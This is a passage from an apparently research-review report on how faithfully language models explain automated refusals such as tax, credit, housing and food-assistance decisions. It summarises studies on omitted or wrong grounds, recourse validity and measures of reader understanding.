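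Errors that the checker misses are more serious, because the loop stops and the text goes out uncorrected. The study didn't look for these errors, relying instead on earlier research that had found none. It also counts vague values as correct, such as when a draft mentions "many" absences without giving a number.

The same kind of loop should be easier to build for the tax letter, which doesn't need to rank anything. The checker would list the papers that the letter describes as missing, and code would compare the list with the file. The code has to check that every paper on the list is missing from the file, and also that every missing paper is on the list. Without the second check, a letter that mentions March but leaves out June will pass.

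### Could a fixed template do the job?

An agency could also avoid most of these problems by using a fixed template instead of a language model. A programmer writes "Your return did not include income statements for [months]", and code fills in the months from the file. If the file is right and the code selects the right sentence, the letter is right. But someone has to write a sentence for every kind of outcome in advance, and a fixed sentence can't answer a follow-up question.

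In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2026), Oshchepkov and Tommasel compared templates with model-written text for music and film recommendations. One template reads "We recommend [track] by [artist] because you frequently listen to [artist]", followed by a sentence about similar users. They tried four prompts for the model. The minimal prompt contained only the recommended item and one sentence about how the recommender works. The context-rich prompt added the user's details, tastes and recent history. The reasoning prompt used the same information but told the model to analyse the user's preferences before writing. The persona prompt told it to write as a critic with a newsletter.

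The language model GPT-4.1-mini gave all the scores and also wrote the explanations in the main comparison. No people rated anything. These are its average scores for music, from 1 to 5, for two of the recommenders. One recommends what similar listeners play, and the other recommends whatever is most popular overall.

| Explanation | Similar listeners: persuasiveness | Similar listeners: transparency | Similar listeners: accuracy | Popularity: persuasiveness | Popularity: transparency | Popularity: accuracy |
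|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 3.05 | 3.92 | 5.00 | 1.97 | 1.01 | 2.76 |
| Minimal prompt | 3.99 | 3.80 | 4.89 | 2.79 | 1.96 | 2.59 |
| Context-rich prompt | 4.38 | 3.73 | 4.52 | 4.03 | 3.52 | 4.59 |
| Reasoning prompt | 4.35 | 3.95 | 4.81 | 4.08 | 3.71 | 4.75 |
| Persona prompt | 4.72 | 3.74 | 4.60 | 4.36 | 3.40 | 4.62 |

For similar listeners, the template has a perfect accuracy score and the persona prompt is the most persuasive. The reasoning prompt looks like a good compromise, since it recovers much of the accuracy that the context-rich prompt loses and is almost as persuasive. For films, however, all three prompts with user information score higher than the template for accuracy.

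The recommender in the popularity columns ignores the user's tastes, so a template that gives popularity as the reason is completely faithful. The judge gave this template almost the lowest possible score for transparency, and much higher scores to text that linked the song to the listener's favourite artists, which had played no part in the recommendation. These scores are less surprising given that "accuracy" in this study means consistency with the user's known preferences. The judge received the user's profile, the item and the explanation, but apparently no description of how the recommender worked, so it couldn't have checked faithfulness to the decision logic.

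Oshchepkov and Tommasel conclude that language models can make an impersonal recommendation look personal, and they warn that such text may be too persuasive. Little is at stake when the recommendation is a song, but in a refusal letter, such text could lead an applicant to believe that their age or occupation had counted against them when the program never used it. Both the tax template and the credit template include a personal profile, which can contain details that had no influence on the decision. A cautious designer would give the model only the facts that the decision logic used in that case.

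## How often do the explanations misstate or omit the grounds of a decision?

A language model can misstate or omit the facts that the decision logic used, even when its prompt contains only those facts. To measure how often this happens, researchers apply the kind of check described earlier to many explanations. A language model lists the claims in each explanation, and code compares the list with the rules or the table of SHAP values.

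### Turning a letter into a list of claims

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, worked out the version for SHAP values that the checking loop described earlier builds on. Besides each feature's rank, value and direction, their extracting model records any assumption in the letter about why the feature matters. Ranks, values and directions each get an accuracy score:

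correct statements ÷ statements made

A letter that gives two values correctly and leaves out a third scores 100%, so omissions need a separate count. The code can't check the assumptions, such as the claim that football fans dislike aggressive play, because they have no counterpart in the table.

The extracting model isn't given the right answers, because it might otherwise read them into a vague sentence. It can still raise a false alarm or miss an error. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ran their extractor on 60 explanations written by people, it flagged eight. Seven contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, and one was a false alarm. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked the extractions from 100 model-written letters by hand and found 94 of them fully correct.

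Extraction is harder when a decision depends on rules, because the model must also work out how the text connects each fact to a rule and each rule to the outcome.

### Right decisions with incomplete grounds

*RGDT-Bench*, published in September 2026, applies the method to 452 cases about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. Six language models answered each prompt 16 times, producing almost 87,000 responses. Unlike in the tax case, the same model makes the decision and writes the grounds for it, and the paper examines the model's written reasoning rather than a letter to an affected person.

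In one example, a claim should fail because the policy doesn't cover it. The claimant also missed a deadline but had a valid waiver. One response correctly rejects the claim but wrongly gives the missed deadline as the reason. A claimant given that reason might appeal with the waiver and lose again.

A response has complete grounds only if it passes five checks. Applied to the tax return, they would be:

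- Rule use: the response relies on the rule that requires a statement for every month.
- Condition: it judges every required condition correctly, so it must cover both March and June.
- Evidence: it supports these judgements with what is in the file.
- Aggregation: it combines them as the rule prescribes, so that any missing statement sends the return back.
- Outcome: it reaches the right decision.

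On average, 40.2% of correct decisions came with incomplete grounds.

| Model | Correct decisions | Correct decisions with incomplete grounds | Same, without the aggregation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 43.9% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 49.1% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
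| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 24.8% | 17.5% |

The standard is strict. In a contract case, the answer had to be negative if the contract contradicted any of three conditions. The model judged all three correctly, noted that the contract contradicted one, and gave the right answer, but it failed the aggregation check because its final step mentioned only that condition. Few readers would complain about that omission. But the average falls only to 35.7% without the aggregation check, so most of the gaps are more serious. The most common failure, in 44.5% of the incomplete responses, was giving a judgement without stating the rule that governs it.

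The automatic check also makes the models look worse than they are. Human reviewers examined 360 responses and agreed with the check on 84.2%. When it marked the grounds as complete, they nearly always agreed (92.7%), but it marked as complete only 78.5% of the responses they considered complete. The real average is therefore probably below 40.2%. It would probably be lower still for the strongest current models, since the larger model in each family did better and all six are fairly small. The prompts also didn't always ask for every ground.

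When the researchers gave the models longer excerpts from contracts and rule manuals, the completeness of the grounds fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Length may not be the only cause, because the longer excerpts also changed where the relevant text appeared. Adding a few misleadingly similar passages made almost no difference to completeness.

Automatic evaluators were poor at spotting incomplete grounds without a list of the right ones. Seventeen evaluators, fourteen of them language models, were tested on how often they scored a complete response above an incomplete one when both had reached the right decision. The best evaluator did so 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 98% of the complete responses but caught only 11% of the incomplete ones.

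GPT-5.6 Sol, which extracted the claims for the benchmark, scored 53.4% as an evaluator. It was far more useful when it only had to list claims for code to compare with a reference. Scoring the evaluators against the benchmark is a little unfair, because their instructions allowed harmless omissions that the benchmark doesn't allow. A model that the researchers trained on the benchmark's verdicts reached 69.2%, which is still unreliable.

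### Favourable facts as reasons for refusal

The models in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues only had to explain decisions. The researchers took 100 people from each of four datasets and simulated an unfavourable decision for each person: a refused loan, a denied promotion, compulsory remedial classes or a rejection from law school. Five models then wrote to all 400 people, with the three most influential features in the prompt. These are the average accuracy scores:

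| Model | Values | Directions | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The direction matters most to the affected person, because it is whether a fact helped or hurt them. With three features per letter, GPT-4o mini got nearly one direction wrong in each letter. Even at Claude's 1.4% error rate, about four letters in a hundred could give a wrong direction.

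Omissions were rare. The letters mentioned between 94% and almost 100% of the top three features, probably because the prompt listed them and required the model to explain each one. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models explaining loan predictions also almost always kept the right features when they were given a ranking and had to return a plain list. When they had to infer the ranking themselves, their lists generally matched the real one poorly. So models can copy reasons reliably, but they make more mistakes when they have to say what the reasons mean.

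In 86% of the direction errors, the letter presented a favourable fact as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this the most common kind of "plausible falsehood". The two small models misrepresented more than half of the favourable features in this way, compared with 3% for Claude.

In the credit data, having no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history each counted in the applicant's favour, although they sound bad. GPT-4o mini never described these facts correctly. Claude got this right in the credit letter quoted earlier, where it pointed out that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same "critical" history.

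Such errors are believable because the model has replaced the pattern in the data with what people generally expect. An applicant is also likely to expect a person without savings to be a worse risk, and nothing in the letter would reveal the mistake. The true statement, that having no savings helped, would look more like an error than the false one.

An automatic test of plausibility could favour an inaccurate letter over an accurate one. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried a test based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". Such a test may flag bizarre claims, but it would also penalise a letter that correctly reports a surprising fact.

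Other errors arose because the prompt contained no good reason for the decision. The simulated school assigned remedial classes to any student with at least a 10% predicted risk of failing. A third of the students in the sample met this threshold even though their three most influential features all pointed towards passing. For these students, the models had to explain an unfavourable decision with three favourable facts. Two models presented strengths as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that their record showed past "challenges". GPT-4o mini also changed the facts in some promotion letters, telling employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few.

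A designer could prevent some of these errors by selecting the features that pushed towards refusal, instead of the most influential features in either direction. The study didn't test this, and those features might each have had very little influence.

### Who receives the false reasons

The errors were more common in letters to some groups than to others. These are the clearest differences:

| Letters | Model | Measure | Groups compared |
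|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | GPT-4o mini | Direction of the most important feature | Women 37%, men 70% |
| Promotion | GPT-4o mini | Direction of the most important feature | Aged 21–30 34%, older 67% |
| Credit | GPT-4o mini | Most important feature identified | Women 65%, men 90% |
| Remedial classes, health withheld | Ministral 14B | Directions of all three features | Poor health 56%, good health 75% |

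The model could produce these differences without information about a person's sex or age. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience was always favourable, because it lowered the predicted risk that the employee would leave. GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability. Women and younger employees more often had one to five years of experience, so they received more of these false reasons. When the researchers relabelled young employees as older, accuracy barely changed (34% to 32%).

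Removing sex and age from the prompt doesn't solve the problem, and it made GPT-4o mini invent more facts. Without this information, the model misreported outside job offers in 20 of 38 cases, compared with 6 of 38 with it.

Removing health from the prompt did help with another error. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its letters to students in poor health and in 2% of those to students in good health. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the prediction model hadn't used it. When the researchers changed only good health to bad in the prompt, mentions rose from 2% to 44%.

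A protected attribute could also affect the tone of a letter. GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positive letters to boys than to girls, and its letters to girls became less positive when the researchers relabelled the girls as boys.

The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant group differences in faithfulness, mainly because they made few errors. But if an agency wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers, the models small enough to run there may be the ones that give more false reasons to women and young people.

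### Checking notices about food assistance

Explanations from agencies can have the same faults even when no language model wrote them. Sunny (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, cites reports from auditors and advocates that California's benefits software issued notices omitting the legal rule behind the decision. The thesis develops a way to check such notices in CalFresh, the state's version of SNAP.

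OpenAI's o1 model translates the state's eligibility rules and the explanation in the notice into logical statements. The facts come from the record of the applicant's appeal hearing. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, then looks for contradictions and lists the rules involved in any it finds.

In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. This was above the $2,082 limit used in the check, so the solver accepted the explanation.

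But the man appealed because someone had told him that unemployment benefits wouldn't count as income. The notice passed the solver's check without mentioning the benefits, because the solver tests whether an explanation is consistent with the rules and facts, and an omission doesn't contradict them. The tax letter that mentions only March would pass for the same reason.

A later version of the work (2026) tested the checker on 50 appeals. The solver examined each explanation first with the agency's real decision and then with the decision reversed. It gave the right verdict in 97.7% of cases. It was worse at identifying the rule involved, with scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale where 1 is perfect.

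This result doesn't show how often real notices are wrong, because Sunny created the faulty ones by reversing decisions. These were also easy to catch, since "Your income is too high" plainly can't justify approving an application. The reversed cases don't include a more realistic fault, a correct refusal with the wrong reason, such as a letter that cites high income when the problem was missing documents. The original thesis gives the same 97.7% for a different test, agreement with judges in 43 appeals, which makes the figure harder to interpret.

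Translating the law into logic is another source of error. o1 translated three sample rules correctly in 85 of 90 attempts with detailed instructions on logical form, compared with 7 of 90 with minimal instructions. People can make mistakes too. The thesis's own reference translation of the income rule makes every household at or below the limit eligible, whereas the regulation only excludes households above it. Under that translation, a truthful notice refusing a low-income applicant for living in the wrong county could fail the check. The later version states the rule correctly.

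## Can an explanation give a true reason and still fail the reader?

The CalFresh checker did not catch omissions, and an omission can make a true explanation useless to the person who acts on it. Arunkumar V measured how often this happens when several rules block the same request.

The public housing family mentioned earlier is one of the study's invented cases. Its income is low enough and it has no disqualifying history, but it has net assets above $100,000 and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, received the rules and the application, wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit, and cited the correct regulation. Everything in the explanation is true, but it leaves out the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will refuse it again.

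### When is one true reason enough?

A reason here means a minimal sufficient reason in the earlier sense, a set of facts just large enough to force the refusal.

An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites, with all other facts left the same, would reverse the decision. Formally, let *x* be the case and *D* the decision function from earlier, and let *C* be the set of cited facts. The explanation is recourse-valid if there is a case *y* that matches *x* on every fact outside *C* and *D(y)* is an approval. The explanation doesn't have to describe the change.

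The change must also keep the request the same, so facts that define the request don't count as part of *C*. One of the study's systems stops developers from starting certain programs with special privileges, but its rules apply only to new programs, not to updates. A developer could get past every rule by calling the request an update, but that would be a different request.

Proposition 1 of the study gives a simple test for recourse validity: the cited facts must include at least one fact from every reason. It holds for these reasons:

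1. Suppose the explanation misses one reason entirely. The person changes only cited facts, so every fact in the missed reason stays as it was. Those facts are sufficient for refusal, so the refusal stands.
2. Now suppose the cited facts include at least one from every reason. The facts that stay the same then can't contain a complete reason.
3. If the unchanged facts could still force a refusal, we could discard superfluous ones until none remained. We would be left with a minimal sufficient set, which is a reason, and step 2 rules that out.
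4. So the unchanged facts can't force a refusal, and some change to the cited facts leads to approval.

In the housing case, the reasons {assets} and {home} have no fact in common, so an explanation that cites only one of them always fails. The tax letter that mentions only March fails in the same way.

Citing one reason can be enough when the reasons overlap. A hospital system might block a nurse from a patient's file for two reasons. The first is that the nurse is not on the ward team and the file is restricted, and the second is that the nurse is not on the ward team and the shift is over. An explanation that cites only the first is recourse-valid, because joining the ward team removes both. But if the nurse instead gets the restriction lifted, the second reason still blocks access.

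Arunkumar V doesn't claim the mathematics as new. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved the general relationship in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), building on work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults. Every minimal change that reverses a decision shares at least one fact with every reason for it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) has a small example in which the only reason consists of two facts, so changing either one is enough to reverse the decision. The housing case is the reverse, with two reasons of one fact each and a single minimal change that involves both facts.

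### Seven rule systems

The proposition lets us predict from the rules alone where a single true reason will fail. Arunkumar V coded seven rule systems and had a program work out every reason for every possible refusal. Four systems control access to documents, code and servers. The other three decide eligibility for SNAP, public housing and federal student aid.

In the benefit systems, most possible refusals have several reasons: 2,176 of 3,108 for SNAP, 2,204 of 2,292 for housing and 3,246 of 3,428 for student aid. These figures count every combination of facts once, so they don't describe real applicants, who probably have fewer problems at once.

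In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons have no single reason that gives recourse. The exception is a set of rules for a code-hosting site like GitHub, where the overlapping reasons all involve the same fact about the user's role, so any one of them gives recourse.

To test language models, Arunkumar V drew 60 refusals from each system, half with one reason and half with several, for 420 cases in total. Twenty models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explained the refusals, but the nine larger models received only the cases with several reasons. The standard prompt contained the rules, the request and the decision, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced 141,750 explanations across several versions of the prompt. Another language model listed the facts each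 explanation cited, and code checked the list against the reasons.

### Correctness stops predicting recourse

Fidelity in this study is the share of explanations that disclose a reason the rule system recorded for the refusal, which is narrower than faithfulness in general. In cases with several reasons, fidelity ranged from 74% to 97% across the 20 models, while recourse validity ranged from 23% to 99%. The last column of this table shows how often a model would have given recourse by citing the same number of facts at random.

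| Model | Fidelity | Recourse validity | Same number of random facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 23% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 40% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 97% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 96% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 99% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% | 45% |

Gemma-3-12B nearly always gave a true reason but barely beat random selection at giving recourse. Gemma-4-31B had lower fidelity but far higher recourse validity. An explanation can offer recourse even if it states only part of a reason. For example, SNAP excludes people who study at least half-time and meet no student exemption. An explanation that mentions only the missing exemption leaves out half of that reason but still points to something the student could change.

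Arunkumar V measured how well fidelity predicts recourse with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one explanation that gives recourse and one that doesn't, both at random. AUROC is the probability that a check gives the first a higher score, with ties counted as half. A perfect check gets 1, and tossing a coin gets 0.5. For a check that only passes or fails each explanation, the formula is

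½ + ½ × (share passed among explanations with recourse − share passed among those without)

If a check passes 90% of both groups, its AUROC is 0.5, because passing doesn't help us distinguish the groups. If it passes 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, its AUROC is 0.9.

For the 11 small open models, fidelity had an AUROC of 0.93 when the refusal had one reason and 0.49 when it had several, as the proposition predicts. Fidelity also reached 0.78 on the GitHub-like rules and only 0.50 to 0.57 in the other six systems, which further supports the prediction. Other checks of correctness did no better, and language models that judged whether the reasons were correct also mostly missed the problem.

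Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% gave the person no way to reverse the refusal. Explanations that stated exactly one reason in full gave the person a way to reverse it about as often as those that stated none (49% against 48%). Those that stated two or more did so 75% of the time.

The number of facts an explanation cited predicted recourse better than any check of correctness did, with an AUROC of 0.75. This reveals a weakness in the recourse measure, since an explanation that lists every changeable fact in the file always passes. Arunkumar V therefore also reports precision, the share of cited facts that belong to some reason. Gemma-4-31B cited 3.5 facts on average with 93% precision, so its high score came from choosing the right facts. Claude Opus 5.5 cited 4.9 facts with 81% precision, so a reader would have to sort through more irrelevant ones.

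### Which reason does the model choose?

A separate test used a made-up system that blocks risky actions by software agents. The order of the system's rules never affected whether it blocked an action, but it affected the explanations. When Arunkumar V reversed the order, recourse validity rose from 32% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71% to 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Models also tended to choose the same reason. When five open models each gave only one reason, any two agreed 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 37% to 48% by chance. They preferred striking reasons, such as an attempt to send data to an unknown website, over shorter ones. If an agency asks a second model to look for omissions, that model may therefore overlook the same reasons as the first.

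### The more reasons, the harder it gets

This table shows recourse validity by the number of reasons for the refusal. The reasoning models are four open models that worked through the problem before answering. The last column shows the average number of facts in the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

| Reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models | Facts to change |
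|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

In cases with several reasons, the four open models gave recourse 40% to 77% of the time when they reasoned little or not at all, and 89% to 99% of the time when they reasoned at length. With long reasoning, their explanations cited less than one extra fact on average, so the improvement didn't come just from listing more facts.

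Refusals with four or more reasons remained difficult. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna each gave recourse in 76% of them at low effort. At high effort Sonnet reached 93% and Luna 88%, but Haiku only 78%. These figures come from just 34 cases.

The CFPB's advice to lenders that more than four reasons are unlikely to help fits such refusals badly, though it is sensible when a score adds up many small influences. The same comments cover automatic refusals, such as when the applicant is bankrupt or a minor, and those work like the housing rules. If five such rules apply and the notice lists only four, an applicant who resolves those four problems will still be refused.

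An applicant refused on the basis of a score may also need to change several things at once. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained models on public lending data and worked out which changes would get a refused applicant approved. Under one of these models, 41.0% of refused applicants could succeed by changing a single feature, 36.8% had to change at least two together, and 22.2% couldn't succeed at all. In 77.3% of cases, a notice listing the four features with the highest SHAP scores contained no feature that would work on its own. Changing several of the listed features together might still work in some of those cases, which would count as a success under recourse validity.

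### What helps

Arunkumar V tried a range of prompts on three small models. These are the recourse validity scores for refusals with several reasons:

| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 2–4 sentences for the audit log | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Tell the person exactly what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Address the person, 2–4 sentences | 36% | 27% | 28% |
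| Address the person, any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Name every rule, 2–4 sentences | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Name every rule, any length | 88% | 84% | 67% |
| Smallest working change supplied | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| All reasons supplied | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Surprisingly, asking the model what the person should change made almost no difference. The model apparently has to find all the obstacles before it can give good advice, and this prompt doesn't make it do that.

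Writing for the person instead of the audit log didn't help much either, unless the model was also allowed to write more. That is a problem for short templates, such as the two or three sentence one Fahland and colleagues proposed.

The most useful instruction was one extra sentence telling the model to name every rule behind the refusal. It raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90%. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points. Two open models given this instruction that also reasoned at length reached 97% to 98%, but only 84% to 90% when the refusal had four or more reasons.

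The extra sentence makes the explanations harder to understand. With it, the small models cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and for 10 of the 11 models, a smaller share of the cited facts belonged to any reason.

An agency that runs the rule system can avoid most of this guesswork by computing the reasons and putting them in the prompt. All three models scored best when given these reasons. They scored lower when given only the smallest change that would alter the decision, partly because the model that extracted the cited facts sometimes missed one that the text clearly named.

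The writing model needs at least the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

### Does the advice work as written?

Under recourse validity, an explanation gets credit for any change to the cited facts, even one it never suggests. For a stricter test, Arunkumar V used a language model to extract the changes each explanation proposed, then ran the decision program with exactly those changes.

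When the prompt told the three small models to say what would need to change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed a change specific enough to test. The proposed changes led to approval in only 17% to 21% of explanations, although 25% to 34% were recourse-valid. The advice worked in 59% to 64% of the recourse-valid explanations and in at most 2% of the rest. Thirteen models also wrote directly to the person, with no length limit. Their advice worked in 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model, and every model's success rate was less than four-fifths of its recourse-validity rate.

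A person who knows which fact to change may still change it by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. Cheon and colleagues found a loan applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve this applicant at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approval only by earning at least 581 less. A letter that gave "credit use" or "income" as the reason would mislead both applicants, since most people would assume that less debt and more income always help.

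### Refusals that nobody can reverse

Some facts can't change, such as a lifetime registration as a sex offender, which permanently bars a family from public housing. When Arunkumar V held these facts fixed, 45% of the SNAP refusals with several reasons were impossible to reverse, as were 70% of those for student aid and 86% of those for housing. These percentages are again shares of possible combinations. An explanation can list every ground for such a refusal and still give the applicant no way to reverse it. The study didn't measure whether models tell the applicant that nothing can be done.

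Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations when no change would help, and alert developers or regulators instead. That seems wrong for a benefits refusal. A person whom the agency has confused with someone else needs to see the false fact to contest it, even if it is the kind of fact nobody could change. Recourse validity measures only how well an explanation guides a person towards a better outcome. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) distinguish explanations that do this from explanations that justify a decision.

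### From coded rules to real applicants

The coded housing rules treat ownership of a suitable home as one fact, but the regulation has exceptions. Under *§ 5.618 Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, in the online edition of US federal rules (eCFR), the bar on assistance doesn't apply to a family that is offering the home for sale or to a victim of domestic violence. A home also doesn't count as suitable if the family shows that it is unsafe, too small or too far from work. A helpful letter would mention these exceptions, since listing a home for sale is much easier than selling it.

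The decision program also lets one fact change while the rest stay the same, which isn't always realistic. If the family sells its home, the proceeds could push its assets further above the limit. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who finds a better-paid job to raise their income. Changing jobs also resets their length of employment, which may count against them, so the lender could refuse again.

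The scores also depend on how a language model read each explanation. In the comparison with a person's lists described earlier, eight explanations were recourse-valid according to the model's lists but not the person's, and the reverse happened once, so the scores may be slightly too high. Nobody checked by hand how well the model extracted the proposed changes, which makes the figures on advice less certain.

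The study's only readers were language models in a small simulation, so no person acted on any of the explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) provides the closest human evidence, from three experiments. Participants played career counsellors who read a letter rejecting a student for an internship and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying. Some letters listed the factors that had mattered most, and others described a specific change that would have led to acceptance.

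Participants had similar success with both kinds of letter. But when the course timetable made the suggested change slow to complete, those who had only the list of factors found quicker alternatives. They also liked the lists least, so their preferences were a poor guide to what helped them.

According to Arunkumar V, each rejection in these experiments had a single reason, so participants never faced the housing family's problem. Before reapplying, a real family might phone the agency, as some of the SNAP applicants would have done, and ask whether anything else would prevent approval.

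## How can one find out whether a lay reader has understood?

A family might phone the housing agency because its letter left out the home, or because the letter mentioned the home in a sentence the family couldn't follow. A program that compares the letter with the rules can detect the omission, but it can't tell whether the family understood the sentence. Researchers measure understanding in four main ways. Here is an example of each for the taxpayer whose March and June statements are missing.

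| Measure | Item for the tax letter |
|---|---|
| Readability formula | Software estimates the school grade needed to read the letter from the length of its words and sentences. |
| The reader's own rating | "I understood why the tax authority sent my return back." (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) |
| Question with a right answer | "Has the tax authority decided whether you are due a refund?" (Yes, it refused / Yes, it approved / No, not yet) |
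| Prediction task | "Suppose your income had been half as high and nothing else had changed. Would the authority still have sent your return back?" |

### What readability formulas count

The best-known formula for English is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The faithful and clear tax letter has 24 words, 2 sentences and 32 syllables, so its grade is 4.8, which is easy enough for a ten-year-old. The letter that mentions only March also gets 4.8, and the false letter about high income gets 4.7. The grades are nearly the same because the formula uses only these counts, not what the letters mean. Shuffling the words within each sentence wouldn't change the grades.

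Readability scores can mislead an agency. In *Clearer Governmental Communication*, Beks van Raaij, Podoynitsyna and Kolkman (2024) used three programs to simplify six difficult government letters and scored the results with LiNT, a readability formula for Dutch. RoBERTa, an older language model, scored best, with all six letters at the easiest level. But a legal expert and a linguist found that its versions had lost important meaning, for example by replacing "decision" with "response". ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, kept the important legal information, yet four of its six letters scored as harder to read than the originals.

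The researchers then gave 72 people three of the letters, some in the original version and some in ChatGPT's. With ChatGPT's version, correct answers rose by more than 20% on average for questions about what the letter meant and by 19% for questions about what to do next. The sample was small and made up of whoever was available, but scores improved for all three letters, including at least one that LiNT had rated as harder.

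Rewriting a text to lower its grade may not help either. In *The Readability Study*, Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2024) gave 2,235 Australian adults information about sciatica and knee arthritis, written at grade 8, 10, 12 or 14 on another formula, SMOG. The average knowledge scores were 9.0, 9.1, 8.9 and 9.1, and readers didn't find the grade 8 version easier to read. A formula is still a quick way to find drafts with fifty-word sentences, but a good grade is very weak evidence that anyone will understand the letter.

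### Feeling that one understands

Asking readers whether they understood takes almost as little effort, and the surveys on business processes and tax refunds rely on such self-ratings. But people often overestimate how well they understand things. Most people, for example, think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

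Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of loan predictions. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Coloured shading, based on SHAP values, showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the risk. After exploring the table, participants wrote down how the model worked, predicted its output in eight new questions and then saw how many they got right. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. One group was 107 online workers, and the other was 40 people from a university mailing list, whom a researcher supervised by video.

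| Stage | Online workers | Supervised participants |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online workers answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, against 1.86 for random guessing. The supervised participants did only slightly better (2.85), but their ratings had already fallen when they tried to write an explanation. They also spent far longer exploring the table (9.8 minutes against 3.8), so they may have taken the writing more seriously.

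Some of the final drop could be due to disappointment, since people who have just learned that they got two out of eight questions right might rate their understanding lower. The online workers' ratings are more convincing evidence, because they barely changed while the workers were getting most of the questions wrong.

The illusion is probably weaker for the tax letter. Chromik and colleagues note that people overestimate their grasp of complicated causes more than their knowledge of facts and procedures, and the study's participants had to work out a whole model from individual examples. A taxpayer can probably tell whether they understood that two papers were missing, but an applicant is more likely to misjudge how well they understood a letter describing how a dozen factors combined into a credit score.

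Readers may also be satisfied with an explanation that adds no information. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best ages for hypothetical people to claim Social Security, the US state pension. During practice, one group received useful explanations of the right answers, another received "placebic" explanations that added nothing new, and a third received none. All three groups then took a test without help. The group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given placebic ones, but the two groups rated their explanations equally satisfying.

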